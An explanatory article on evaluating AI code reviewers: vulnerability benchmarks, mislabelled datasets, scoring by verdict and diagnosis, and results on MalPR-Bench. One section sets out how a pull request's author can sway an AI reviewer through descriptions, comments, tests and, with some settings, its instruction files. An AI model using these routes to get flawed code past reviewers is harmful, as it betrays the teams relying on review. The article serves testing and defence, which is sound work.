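# Testing AI code reviewers: missed vulnerabilities, manipulation of the verdict, and what human review adds

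## What AI code review does and what it is asked to catch

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it is merged into the shared version of the code. Most teams organise review around the pull request, a proposed set of code changes that the author submits with a title and description. In AI code review, a learned system does some of the reading. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and the code-hosting service GitHub all offer agents that check pull requests for security flaws before the merge.

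Ordinary code review checks whether a change works and whether other people will be able to maintain it. Security review also checks whether the change creates or leaves open an exploitable path in the surrounding system (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *From Verdict to Diagnosis*). Code that does exactly what its author intended can still create such a path or leave one open.

Teams are handing code review to AI largely because there is so much of it. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites GitHub's report that coding agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026. It also cites Faros AI, a developer analytics vendor, which compared each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI adoption and found that 31.3% more pull requests were merged without any review when adoption was highest. This is a before-and-after comparison, so AI adoption may not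 account for all of the rise. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, Copilot performs more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, and more than 12,000 organisations run it on every pull request.

### One pull request, from submission to merge

Suppose a developer at an online shop writes a page where customers can download an invoice by entering its number. She works on a branch, a separate version of the code, and opens a pull request when the page is ready. GitHub displays her title and description above the diff, the lines the change adds and removes.

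Automated checks usually run first. They compile the code, run the tests and apply rule-based scanners such as CodeQL, which search for known dangerous patterns. These checks carry a risk because they may run newly written code with access to the project's passwords and permissions. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that the company therefore treats its own coding agent like an outside contributor, and automated workflows on the agent's pull requests wait for a person's approval. Administrators can now turn off this requirement.

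The AI reviewer runs next, if someone has set one up. By default, Copilot reviews a pull request only on request, and only once. According to GitHub's documentation, it does not review later commits unless the team has turned on reviews of new pushes or somebody asks again. It also skips dependency files such as package.json, which list the outside libraries a program uses, so another tool has to check them. Anthropic's service runs several agents over the diff in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem, and then runs a verification step to discard false alarms. The remaining findings appear as comments on the relevant lines, after about 20 minutes on average. OpenAI's Codex posts only problems in its two most serious grades, according to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*.

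A review can contain a verdict, which is the decision to approve or block the change, and a diagnosis, which is the account of what is wrong, where, and with what consequence. Products differ in how much weight the verdict carries. Anthropic's check always finishes with a neutral result, so it never blocks a merge by itself, and Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* states that approval is "still a human call". Since September 2026, administrators on GitHub have been able to count Copilot's approval towards the number a repository requires, as GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced. With this setting on, Copilot's approval can replace a human one instead of only advising the person who approves. The setting is in public preview and off by default, administrators can limit it to chosen file paths, and new commits cancel an approval already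 given.

When an AI reviewer makes no comment, the shop can't tell whether it examined the access rules for invoices and found them sound, or never considered them. Copilot makes no comment in 29% of its reviews. GitHub presents this as a virtue, and it is one for developers tired of pedantic remarks.

After the AI review, a colleague is supposed to read the diff and the AI's comments, ask for corrections, and approve the change before the developer merges it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular repositories and found no recorded review on 61% of them. Of those with a review, 59% had reviews from agents only. Maintainers may well have looked at some of these changes without leaving a record, so the figures probably overstate how often no person was involved, by an unknown amount. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI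 Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, use the term "closed-loop AI review" for pull requests that AI systems both write and review. They find that some products, including Copilot and Codex, are used both to write changes and to review them.

### Vulnerabilities, CVE and CWE

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what a program's security rules forbid, such as reading another customer's records or running commands on the server. Two public catalogues give vulnerabilities standard names, and the catalogues' abbreviations are easy to mix up.

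Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a catalogue of individual, publicly disclosed flaws. According to the CVE Program's *About CVE*, it has one record for each vulnerability, and organisations around the world assign and publish these records. CVE-2025-2857, for example, is a flaw in the Firefox browser. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of flaw, any of which may appear in thousands of unrelated programs.

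Testers use both CVE records and CWE types. A CVE record generally leads to the change that fixed the flaw, and Yang and colleagues worked backwards from such fixes to the changes that had introduced the flaws. A flaw that a reviewer stops before the merge never reaches users and will rarely get a CVE, so the catalogue mostly lists flaws that earlier reviews let through, which makes it good material for a test. CWE types help after detection. Ristea, McFadden and colleagues argue in *Direction for Detection* that being told only that some code is vulnerable does little to help a person decide how urgent the flaw is or how to repair it. Static analysis tools in industrial use, such as CodeQL, therefore report a type.

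### Three kinds of AI reviewer

"AI reviewer" covers any learned system that judges code for flaws, and these systems differ most in how much code reaches them.

The narrowest kind of AI code reviewer is a classifier trained on single functions. A function is a named block of code that does one job, usually in a few dozen lines. Researchers collect functions from before and after known security fixes, label them vulnerable or safe, and train a model to predict the label of new functions. Academic work has concentrated on this design. Ristea and colleagues surveyed 87 influential papers on learned detectors from 2016 to 2024 and found that 63% take a function as input and return a judgement on that same function, while 86% include a version of the task with only a yes-or-no answer. Of the 82 papers that covered one programming language, 70 covered C or C++. Such a classifier has no access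 to the code that calls the function, so it cannot detect whether that code has already checked a dangerous-looking value. Some researchers' datasets exclude flaws that span several functions.

A language model that receives a diff or a whole file can also relate one changed function to another, read the description, and explain possible problems in prose. But it works only from the text it is given. If the line that determines whether the invoice page is safe is in a file outside that text, the model's verdict on the page is a guess.

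An agent is a language model inside a harness, the program that gives the model its tools and instructions and runs it through a task. The tools let the agent open other files, search for every place that calls a function, and read how neighbouring pages handle the same problem. Yang and colleagues gave their agents a diff, the commit message and a copy of the whole repository, with no hint about the flaw. The agents found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the known flaws, depending on the model. Evidently, an agent may have access to the file it needs to identify a flaw and still not understand that file.

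Most commercial services in 2026 are of this last kind. In October 2025, GitHub (2025) described a preview that gave Copilot's reviewer tools for gathering project context, along with plans to combine the model with rule-based scanners. The design became generally available the following March, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review now runs on an agentic architecture* (2026). Anthropic's agents examine a change in the context of the full codebase. OpenAI's *Codex Security* describes a separate product that scans repositories commit by commit and tries to confirm likely flaws in an isolated environment before reporting them. CodeRabbit, which has more than 300,000 installations on GitHub's marketplace, is harder to classify because the company does not disclose the model or how it is set up, so Chen and colleagues had to treat it as a black box.

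A team that installs a reviewer described as an agent may get something much closer to a model reading a diff, without realising it. Copilot, for example, gathers context using GitHub's system for running automated jobs. If that system is unavailable, or an organisation has disabled the machines it runs on without supplying its own, GitHub still produces a review, but without the project-wide context.

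### A bad line and a missing check

The invoice page shows why this difference in reach matters. Suppose the developer fetches the invoice with this line:

```
db.query("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE number = '" + number + "'")
```

The code pastes whatever the customer typed into a command for the database. A customer who types database instructions where the number should go can make the database carry them out. This is an injection flaw, one of the oldest kinds, and both the dangerous operation and the customer's input are there in the diff. The standard repair passes the number separately, so that the database treats it purely as data:

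```
db.query("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE number = ?", number)
```

The new line is safe from injection, but it still returns any invoice to anyone who enters its number, because nothing checks that the invoice belongs to the logged-in customer. MITRE's *CWE-639* calls this type of flaw Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key. Its first remedy, also given in GCVE's *CWE-639*, is to check on every data access that the user has the right to the requested record.

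No line in the diff is wrong. To recognise the flaw, a reviewer has to know that invoices belong to particular customers, that the shop means to keep them private, and that no other part of the program already does the checking. The last of these is hard to tell from the diff, because many applications have a shared filter that refuses requests for other people's records before a page's own code runs. If the shop has such a filter and it covers the new page, the change is fine. Otherwise, every customer can see every other customer's invoices. The diff is identical in both cases, so a reviewer who sees only the diff must either flag many harmless changes or miss some dangerous ones.

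Chen and colleagues distinguish present-type from absence-type flaws. A reviewer can establish a present-type flaw, such as the injection, from behaviour visible in the code. For an absence-type flaw, the reviewer must show that a path lacks protection and explain why it needs some, perhaps by pointing to a neighbouring page that performs the same operation with the check. An authorisation flaw can be either type. If the developer had deleted an existing ownership check, the flaw would count as present-type because the deletion would appear in the diff.

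They separately record how far the evidence lies from the changed lines: in the diff itself, elsewhere in the same files, in other files that the change calls or imports, or in files related only because they do a similar job. The last group is furthest away because no call or import leads a reviewer there. The evidence for an injection flaw can also lie further from the diff, for instance when the customer's text passes through several other files before it reaches the database.

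A complex flaw is one that a reviewer can recognise only by combining facts from several places, such as other files, program states or the rules the application should enforce. Such flaws also occur outside web pages. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, from the Wasmtime project, a change made the program expect one kind of table index while a caller outside the diff kept passing another, so the program could reach the wrong table. The Firefox flaw mentioned earlier let a compromised, restricted process obtain powers from its privileged parent. To spot it, a reviewer had to connect the code for messages between processes with how Windows grants access to resources and with the browser's boundary between trusted and untrusted processes.

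The size of a diff is a poor guide to how serious its bugs are. Anthropic reports that its AI reviewer flagged a routine-looking one-line change that would have broken authentication for a production service, and that the engineer later said they would not have caught it alone. The example is believable, though Anthropic sells the reviewer and chose the example itself.

### What the author controls, and what the defender controls

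Much of what an AI reviewer reads comes from the person whose work it is reviewing. In Chen and colleagues' threat model, the pull request's author controls the diff, the title, the description, and everything the pull request adds or modifies in the repository, including comments, documentation and tests. The defender controls the review system and the repository as it stood before the change.

If a developer writes in a comment on the invoice page that another layer checks ownership, the reviewer still has to verify that claim in the older code. A passing test also needs checking, because a test that requests only the test customer's own invoice will pass whether or not the page protects other customers' invoices.

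The boundary can move with a product's settings. The defender's team writes instruction files that tell an AI reviewer what to look for. Until July 2026, Copilot read these files from the base branch, the version of the code that the team had already accepted. It now reads them from the head branch, the author's version, so that teams can try out new instructions before merging them (GitHub, 2026). As a result, the author of a pull request can edit some of the instructions under which Copilot reviews it. Codex and Anthropic's service also take guidance from files in the repository, and anyone adopting a reviewer should find out which branch supplies its instructions.

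Most vulnerabilities are honest mistakes. Ristea and colleagues left malware out of their survey partly because security flaws are generally mistakes in particular places, while detecting malware is an adversarial problem that concerns the purpose of a whole program. Yang and colleagues likewise used changes that introduced flaws by accident. But a hostile outside contributor, or someone using a colleague's stolen account, can add flaws deliberately, and the text accompanying the change may then be meant to mislead. Testers therefore have to measure whether such text sways the verdict. Chen and colleagues apply the same distrust to changes written by agents, though they do not assume that ordinary contributors mean harm. Their term "malicious PR" can therefore be misleading, because it covers any test case with a known flaw to find, including incomplete repairs that projects' own developers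 once merged in good faith.

The invoice code would be the same whether the developer forgot the ownership check or left it out on purpose. An AI reviewer cannot know her intent, and does not need to know it to decide whether to merge the code. An honest developer who wrongly believes that a shared filter protects the page will say so in her description, and a reviewer that accepts her word will miss the flaw, just as it would if she had lied. Intent matters more to the test's designer. Accidental flaws test how a reviewer handles honest mistakes, and a reviewer that does well on them may still fail against an author who is trying to get a flaw past it.

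## Choosing test cases that do not inflate the score

By 2020, several research papers had reported neural networks that detected vulnerabilities with accuracies of up to 95%. *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) tested four of these detectors on functions from real projects, including the Chromium browser and the Debian operating system. Without retraining, the detectors lost about 73% of their reported performance on average. Retraining them on real code reduced the loss to about 54%. One of them, VulDeePecker, had a published precision of 86.9%, meaning that nearly nine in ten of the vulnerabilities it reported were real. On the real code, its precision was 11.12% before retraining and 17.68% after.

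The high scores were due in good part to how researchers built their tests. They would train a model on most of a collection of labelled functions and test it on the rest, so the model could score well by learning quirks that appeared in both parts. Some collections consisted of short artificial programs, each demonstrating a textbook flaw. Others contained real code labelled by a rule-based scanner, and the labels included the scanner's mistakes. Chakraborty and colleagues also found that training and test data overlapped, with duplicates reaching 68%, so a model could classify some test functions correctly by having memorized them. They also found that the models relied on features unrelated to the flaws, such as variable and function names.

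### Rare flaws and wrong labels

In the most realistic dataset available in 2020, about 45% of the functions were vulnerable. In a working codebase, nearly every function is safe, and that difference alone can greatly reduce a detector's precision. Suppose a detector flags 90% of vulnerable functions and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If half the test functions are vulnerable, about 95% of its reports are correct. If the test instead contains 1,110 vulnerable functions and 913,249 others, the detector flags 999 of the vulnerable ones but also raises more than 45,000 false alarms, so only about 2% of its reports are correct.

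The test data in Real-Vul has those proportions. Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues (2024) describe this dataset, which they built to imitate a scan of a whole project, in *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets*. They took ten large C and C++ projects, used the earliest-fixed 80% of the known flaws for training and the rest for testing, and added the other functions in each codebase. Two of the four detectors tested, LineVul and DeepWukong, had precision of 87% to 96% on their original datasets. On Real-Vul, the largest fall in precision among the four was 95 points, which leaves a detector with about 1% at best. Some of that fall comes from the arithmetic above and would happen even if the detector had not got any worse. Developers would still experience the full fall, since somebody has to read the false alarms.

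Real-Vul also corrected a labelling problem in the dataset the 2020 team had released to improve on earlier ones. When a commit repaired one function, the 2020 method labelled the unchanged functions around it safe. If a later commit repaired one of those, the same code entered the dataset again as vulnerable. About 15% of the vulnerable samples also appeared in the dataset labelled safe. Real-Vul compares digital fingerprints of the functions to remove these duplicates, and labels the remaining functions "uncertain" because they may contain undiscovered flaws.

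A more basic error was to assume that every function changed in a security fix had been vulnerable. A programmer who fixes one function by adding a parameter may also have to edit the functions that call it, even if they were safe. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) checked by hand 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three popular datasets. They found that 39 of the BigVul functions were vulnerable, as were 47 from Devign and 65 from DiverseVul. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) checked 50 functions labelled vulnerable in Devign and accepted 24% of the labels. These two careful teams' estimates for Devign differ by about a factor of two, so a tester should record the reason for each label.

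Ding and colleagues responded with PrimeVul, a dataset of 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 safe functions. They labelled a function vulnerable only if it was the sole function that a security fix changed, or if the official description of the flaw identified it. Manual checks found 86% of the labels correct under the first rule and 92% under the second. They removed copies, including those that differed only in spacing. In one earlier dataset, 18.9% of the vulnerable test functions had an exact copy in the training data. They also split the data by date. Earlier researchers had usually split theirs at random, so a model could train on a repaired function and then be tested on the older, vulnerable version.

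The model StarCoder2 had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 68.26% on BigVul. Its score fell to 3.09% on PrimeVul, or 18.05% when Ding and colleagues trained it on PrimeVul. The rarity of vulnerable functions explains less of this drop than it does for Real-Vul, because they are already scarce in BigVul, at 4.5% by Risse and colleagues' count, against 2.7% of PrimeVul's test data. Accuracy rose from 96.20% on BigVul to 97.09% on PrimeVul, but a program that called every function in the PrimeVul test safe would be 97.3% accurate. The high accuracies that early detectors were known for therefore mean little unless the share of vulnerable code is also reported.

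All of this makes it hard to judge progress from published scores. Ristea and colleagues plotted the F1 scores that researchers had reported on three common datasets over the years and found no significant upward trend. They caution that papers split and clean the same dataset differently, so the plot can't show that the detectors failed to improve.

### What pairs of vulnerable and repaired code reveal

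PrimeVul also contains 5,480 pairs, each with a vulnerable function and its fixed version. The two versions share at least 80% of their text. A detector gets credit for a pair only if it flags the vulnerable function and passes the fixed one. Flipping a coin for each function would get a quarter of the pairs right. GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, got 12.94% right, and in more than half the pairs it flagged both versions as vulnerable. GPT-4 is several generations old, so this result is weak evidence about the models in current products.

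PrimeVul's pairs remain useful for exposing scores that don't reflect real ability. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (Kaniewski, Krämer and colleagues, September 2026) used them to test detectors that look up descriptions or examples of known flaws and add them to the model's prompt. Of 31 published studies of such systems, only six came with enough code and documentation to run. The team compared five of the six, using 22 openly available models small enough to run locally. The best combination of system and model judged 22% of the pairs correctly. One of the five systems had a published result of 34% with GPT-4o, a commercial model, but reached at most 21% with the open models.

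One combination had an F1 score of 0.67 but got almost none of the pairs right, because it called nearly everything vulnerable. On balanced pairs, a detector that flags everything finds all the flaws and half of its reports are correct, which gives an F1 of two-thirds. That score would look respectable in a paper, even though the detector does not distinguish vulnerable code from safe code.

These models had roughly 3 to 32 billion parameters and judged single functions, so the low figures don't predict how well a commercial agent that can search a repository would do. The need to test repaired code as well applies more easily to such agents. A reviewer that flags every invoice page will flag the one with the missing ownership check, and only testing it on a repaired version of that page will show that it can't tell the two apart.

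### When one function is not enough

A correctly labeled test case can still be impossible to judge from the code it includes. One function in DiverseVul, from the machine-learning library TensorFlow Lite, divides a size by the number of pieces its caller specifies. If that number is zero, the program crashes. This is a vulnerability only if some caller can pass zero, and checking that requires seeing other functions.

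Risse and colleagues looked for this problem in the 151 functions they had confirmed as vulnerable. In every one, they needed information from outside the function to establish the flaw, usually how another function behaved or what values callers could pass in. Many functions labeled "safe" would likewise become vulnerable if called carelessly. Yet models had been scoring well on these datasets, so the team trained a simple classifier on word counts alone, discarding the order and structure of the code. It performed about as well as the leading detectors. Word counts can't show whether a check comes before a dangerous operation, so scores at this level are no evidence that a detector identifies the flaw itself.

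The two researchers who did the labelling agreed on 98% of these judgements, but the striking result of "all 151" partly reflects how they assigned blame. Where a check in either a function or its caller would have fixed the flaw, they labelled only the function being called. Such a function depends on its callers almost by definition. A team that requires every function to check its own inputs could call the missing check a defect without opening another file.

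The same goes for the invoice page in the previous section, where the code pasted a customer's text into a database command. Nobody can exploit that line if earlier code rejects everything except digits, but a reviewer should still flag it, because the safe version is no harder to write and the earlier code may change. Risse and colleagues address whether a flaw is exploitable, which is a stricter test than whether it deserves a comment. Their functions also came from C and C++ projects, where memory errors are common, but the invoice page's missing ownership check similarly depended on facts outside the page's code.

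This argument is a criticism of tests that withhold a function's callers, not of reviewers that can open them. Missing callers also make results on pairs harder to interpret. Ding and colleagues concede that judging a function alone "may be asking an impossible question", so a low score on PrimeVul can reflect a weak detector, missing information, or both. Supplying the whole repository makes the test fairer, but even the repository can lack necessary information, since two of the 151 flaws depended on the system on which the program was running.

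### Building a case from a known flaw

Yang and colleagues built their 265 test cases from whole changes in nine open-source projects, and a team can follow the same procedure with flaws from its own history. The tester starts with a security report and the commit that fixed the flaw, then writes down the root cause without showing it to the reviewer.

The next step is to find the change that introduced the flaw. Automatic tools usually look for the commit that last edited the lines the fix touched, which is often the wrong one. If the fix for the invoice page adds an ownership check, there is no faulty line to look up, and the neighbouring lines may have last changed in a formatting cleanup. Yang and colleagues instead had an agent trace the code's history, and treated its answer as a guess until they had tested it. Once they had the right change, they kept all of it, including unrelated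 edits, because a real reviewer has to read those too.

They made the fixed version by applying the later repair on top of the change that introduced the vulnerability. Where the repair didn't fit the older code, an agent adapted it, with instructions to preserve both the new feature and the protection.

They then checked the pair with a proof of concept, an input or program that triggers the flaw. They ran the same one, in the same way, on three versions of the code:

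| Version | Expected result | What another result may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Parent, just before the change | The flaw does not appear | The flaw is older than the change |
| Introducing change | The flaw appears | The tester has traced the wrong change, or the flaw is out of reach |
| Repaired change | The flaw does not appear | The repair is incomplete |

For the invoice page, the proof of concept would log in as one customer and request another customer's invoice. The request would fail on the parent commit, which has no invoice page, succeed on the commit that adds the page, and fail again after the repair. A tester should also confirm that customers can still download their own invoices after the repair, because a repair that broke the page entirely would also make the request fail.

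Yang and colleagues accepted a case only if the failure matched the root cause, so timeouts, failed builds and unrelated crashes did not count. For memory errors they used a sanitizer, a tool that reports illegal memory access while a program runs. This method settled most cases, but 48 of the 265 needed human judgement. In one Firefox case, two parts of the browser could use the same text at the same time, and the sanitizer reported nothing even though the test ran the relevant code. In a FreeType case, the program had reserved more memory than it needed, which hid the illegal access.

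Seven of the cases deliberately break the pattern in the table because the change under review was a failed repair, so the flaw appears in the parent too. One SQLite fix checked for a 30-byte header where the code needed 46 bytes. A reviewer should notice that such a repair is inadequate, but a tester should count these cases separately from changes that create a flaw.

For the fixed versions, the agents read the project's code as of the later fix, including anything else that had changed by then, while the replay ran on the older code with the fix applied. A team building its own cases can avoid this mismatch by giving the reviewer the exact code used in the replay. Either way, the fixed version is a control for only one flaw, and the code may well contain others.

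### Reversing a fix or using the original change

There is a cheaper way to get a vulnerable pull request, which is to take the repaired code and undo the repair. Most of the vulnerable pull requests in Chen and colleagues' benchmark derive from later fixes, either reversed or only partly applied. For the invoice page, the reversed diff might come down to one deleted line:

```
- if invoice.customer != current_user: return forbidden()
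```

Reversing the fix makes this line appear in the diff as a deletion, which leaves the reviewer little to work out. The original change had the same flaw, but to find it there, a reviewer had to notice that the line was missing.

A reversed fix also differs in size and description from the change that introduced the vulnerability. It is about as small as the fix was, whereas the median introducing change in Yang and colleagues' set touches four files and 173 lines, and 106 of the 265 touch more than five files. The original change comes with the message its author wrote at the time, but for a reversed fix the tester has to invent a reason for the change, and that reason becomes part of the test.

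Reversed fixes are probably easier test cases, but none of these studies ran the same reviewers on both versions of the same flaws, so the size of the difference is unknown. Reversed fixes imitate sabotage fairly well, since a saboteur might well remove a check and offer an innocent explanation. To find out how a reviewer handles honest mistakes in new features, a team needs the original changes. It should report the two sets separately, because a combined average would depend mainly on how many of each it included.

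### Flaws the model may have read about

A team that buys an AI reviewer doesn't see the model's training data, so it can't check whether its test cases are in it. That data may well include public advisories and fixes. A model trained on a description of a flaw might recognise the code and repeat the published explanation, and its score would then be a poor measure of how well it finds flaws that nobody has described yet.

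The team can stop the reviewer from looking up the answer during the test. Yang and colleagues removed the repository's history, turned off web access and withheld the security record and the CVE number. These steps don't remove what the model learned in training, so they also compared each model's recall on flaws fixed before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. They kept the mix of projects and flaw types the same in both periods because newer flaws might be of an easier kind.

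Five models had documented training cutoffs with fixes dated both before and after them. Recall was 6.5 to 9.7 points lower on the later fixes for four of these models, and 2.6 points higher for GPT-6 sol. The drops weakly suggest that the models remembered some of the earlier fixes, but the intervals for all five differences include zero. The interval for Claude Sonnet 5 runs from a 22-point drop to a 2.4-point gain, so the comparison can neither establish an effect nor rule out a large one. The comparison was impossible for Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.6 because their training data runs through June 2026, the last month from which the team had collected fixes.

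The date of a fix is also an imperfect guide to whether the model saw the flaw in training. A fix from before the cutoff may never have entered the training data, and people sometimes discuss a flaw in public before anyone repairs it. A tester should therefore record both when the flaw became public and when the fix appeared, and add new cases whenever the vendor changes the model. Flaws from a company's own private code are a good source if the vendor does not train on that code. A company may have only a dozen, too few for a precise score but enough to check whether a reviewer that does well on famous projects also does well on the company's code.

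## Scoring a review by its diagnosis as well as its verdict

Once a team has its vulnerable changes and their fixed versions, it has to decide what counts as a success. The simplest approach is to look only at the verdict. Each change is either vulnerable or safe, the reviewer either flags it or clears it, and four measures summarise the results:

```
Recall              = vulnerable changes flagged / all vulnerable changes
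Precision           = vulnerable changes flagged / all changes flagged
False positive rate = safe changes flagged / all safe changes
Paired accuracy     = pairs with the vulnerable version flagged
                      and the fixed version cleared / all pairs
```

Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse because both involve false alarms. Precision is the chance that a flagged change has a flaw, while the false positive rate is the chance that a safe change gets flagged.

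Testers can also calculate precision over individual findings, which matters more to the person reading the comments. But someone then has to check every finding, including those unrelated to the target vulnerability, since they may be real flaws that nobody had recorded. Yang and colleagues therefore count each model's findings without estimating what share were real. They also record how often the first finding was the right one, since a developer may read no further. Grok 4.6's first finding was the right one in roughly half the test cases, while its recall was 78.1%.

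A program that flags everything has perfect recall and looked respectable by F1 in the previous section, but its false positive rate is 100%. Some published detectors come close to flagging everything. *AEGIS* (2026) compares several detectors, including an earlier system called GPTLens, on PrimeVul's 435 test pairs. Running on the old model GPT-3.5, GPTLens caught 93.8% of the vulnerable functions but also flagged 94.7% of the repaired ones, so it judged both functions correctly in only 20 pairs. The paper's own detector got 122 pairs right even though it caught just half of the vulnerable functions, so comparing the two by recall alone would favor the worse one.

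Paired accuracy can mislead too. A program that flags each function at random, with probability p, gets p(1 − p) of the pairs right. It also gets the same share exactly backwards, clearing the vulnerable function and flagging the fixed one. Subtracting the backwards pairs from the correct ones therefore removes what guessing contributes. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, call the result the net score. Four of the models they tested on 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions show why it helps to report all the outcomes:

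| Model | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Backwards | Net score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 21.7 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 9.5 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 15.8 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 9.2 | 0.67 |

Qwen3-8B, a small open model, beats Claude Opus 4.8 on paired accuracy, but it gets far more pairs backwards and has a lower net score. GPT-5.2 flagged both versions most of the time, so it has the fewest correct pairs of the four but matches the best F1. Across all 42 combinations of model and test set, Cichoń and Dmitruk found that F1 correlated strongly with how often a model flagged both versions (a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match) and only weakly with paired accuracy (0.16).

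These models received only single functions, but the problem with F1 comes from how it is calculated, so it would distort a test of agents in the same way.

### Precision when flaws are rare

Precision falls when flaws are rare, as it did on Real-Vul, and the same arithmetic applies to pull requests. Suppose a team submits 1,000 changes, of which 10 are vulnerable, and its reviewer has a recall of 78%, about that of the best model in Yang and colleagues' test. On average it flags 7.8 of the vulnerable changes. Its precision then depends mostly on how it treats the other 990:

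| False positive rate | Vulnerable changes flagged | Safe changes flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.8 | 99 | 7% |
| 1% | 7.8 | 9.9 | 44% |

In general, if b is the share of changes that are vulnerable:

```
precision = (recall × b) / (recall × b + false positive rate × (1 − b))
```

Better recall would hardly improve precision here. A reviewer that caught all 10 flaws but still flagged 10% of safe changes would have a precision of only 9%. A reviewer with 78% recall would need a false positive rate of about 0.8% for half its flags to be right. This matters when a team is choosing between slightly higher recall and far fewer false alarms, because developers who find that 13 flags in 14 are wrong will probably stop reading them.

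The assumed 1% share of vulnerable changes is plausible. During 30 days of beta testing, OpenAI scanned more than 1.2 million commits with Codex Security and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings, or just under one per hundred commits. These are OpenAI's own counts of its product's findings, so they include any false alarms and leave out whatever the product missed. A commit is also often smaller than a pull request. If a team cares only about critical flaws, and these occur as rarely as in OpenAI's count, even a 1% false positive rate gives a precision of about 5%.

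### Blocking a change for the wrong reason

All these measures count a flagged vulnerable change as a success, whatever the reviewer wrote about it. Chen and colleagues describe a case where that is plainly wrong. A change to an automation platform let users resume a paused run by sending its identifier. The new code checked that the user had access to the project in the web address, but older code then fetched the saved run by its identifier alone, and nothing checked that the run belonged to that project. A user with the identifier of a run in another project could resume it and see its saved conversation. The invoice page's missing ownership check was much the same mistake.

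CodeRabbit blocked the change, but its comment was about how the browser displayed secrets and didn't mention the missing project check. A developer who fixed only what the comment described would still have merged the flaw, and might have felt safer because the code had been through a security review.

Chen and colleagues built MalPR-Bench (August 2026) to measure how often this happens. It has 89 malicious changes, meaning changes with a known flaw, and 50 benign controls, which are changes with the complete fix. Before grading any reviews, the team wrote down each target vulnerability, the facts that a review must establish, and the alternative descriptions they would accept. Each review then receives three yes-or-no scores:

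| Score | What the review must do | In the paused-run case |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Block the change | Block it, for any reason |
| Identification | Describe the affected behaviour, the missing or broken security condition, and the consequence | Explain that the lookup ignores the project, which gives users access to other projects' runs |
| Evidence | Identify the flaw and support the diagnosis with correct facts and code locations | Point to the identifier the user controls, the lookup, and code showing that the lookup should be limited to one project |

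A block is attributable only if the review earns all three. CodeRabbit earned only the first. A comment reading just "authorisation issue" would also have failed on identification, because the developer couldn't tell from it what to change.

A reviewer can also identify a flaw correctly without blocking the change. Chen and colleagues also tested PRGuard, their own reviewer, which checks a suspected flaw against the repository before reporting it. Running on GPT-5.5, PRGuard identified the target flaw in 54 of 63 flawed changes but blocked only 43, so it failed to block at least 11 changes that it had diagnosed correctly. Those 11 count as successes if somebody on the team reads every comment, but a team that merges whatever the reviewer doesn't block would merge the flaws.

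Verdicts were also less stable than diagnoses. When the researchers ran PRGuard a second time on 44 of the changes, the verdict differed on 18% of them with GPT-5.5 and 25% with DeepSeek v4-pro, while the diagnosis differed on only 5% and 7%. Running each case only once can therefore give a tester the wrong impression of a reviewer, particularly if the tester records only the verdict.

### CodeRabbit's results and where the cases came from

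Chen and colleagues ran CodeRabbit on 31 of the flawed changes. They counted a change as blocked if CodeRabbit posted a security finding that it rated Critical or Major, so the verdicts depend partly on how the researchers interpreted its severity ratings. CodeRabbit blocked 10 of the 12 changes that came from production software, but only 4 of those blocks were attributable.

It did worse on missing guards, the absence-type flaws described earlier. It blocked 9 of the 14 such cases but identified the missing protection in only 3. Of the 17 present-type cases, it blocked 15 and identified the flaw in 13.

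PRGuard, running on DeepSeek, did much better on the missing guards, blocking 9 and identifying the missing guard in all 9. But PRGuard had a large part in choosing the cases. To find the production flaws, the researchers used a language model to narrow about 890 candidate changes from project histories to about 80. PRGuard, running on GPT-5.5, reviewed those and blocked 19. The researchers confirmed 14 of the flaws in the source code and got a working proof of concept for 12. Any flaw that PRGuard missed at that stage could not have entered the set.

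The remaining 19 cases came from project histories without PRGuard's help. Subtracting the production results from the published totals gives CodeRabbit's figures for them:

| Source of cases | Cases | CodeRabbit: blocked | CodeRabbit: attributable | PRGuard: blocked | PRGuard: attributable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project histories | 19 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| Production flaws that PRGuard found | 12 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
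| Total | 31 | 24 | 16 | 22 | 19 |

CodeRabbit had more attributable blocks on the cases that PRGuard did not choose. PRGuard's overall lead comes entirely from the production set, which also supplies 9 of the 14 missing guards. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the selection favours the GPT-5.5 version and treat the DeepSeek run as independent. But the DeepSeek run used the same pipeline, so flaws that suited one version may well have suited the other.

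None of this justifies CodeRabbit's six misdirected blocks on the production set. They show that a widely used product can block a change and give the wrong reason, and that a tester who records only verdicts won't notice. It is much less certain how often this happens on ordinary changes. The gap between the verdict and diagnosis scores was six cases in 12 on the production set and two in 19 on the other, so a buyer should not treat 4 in 12 as CodeRabbit's usual rate.

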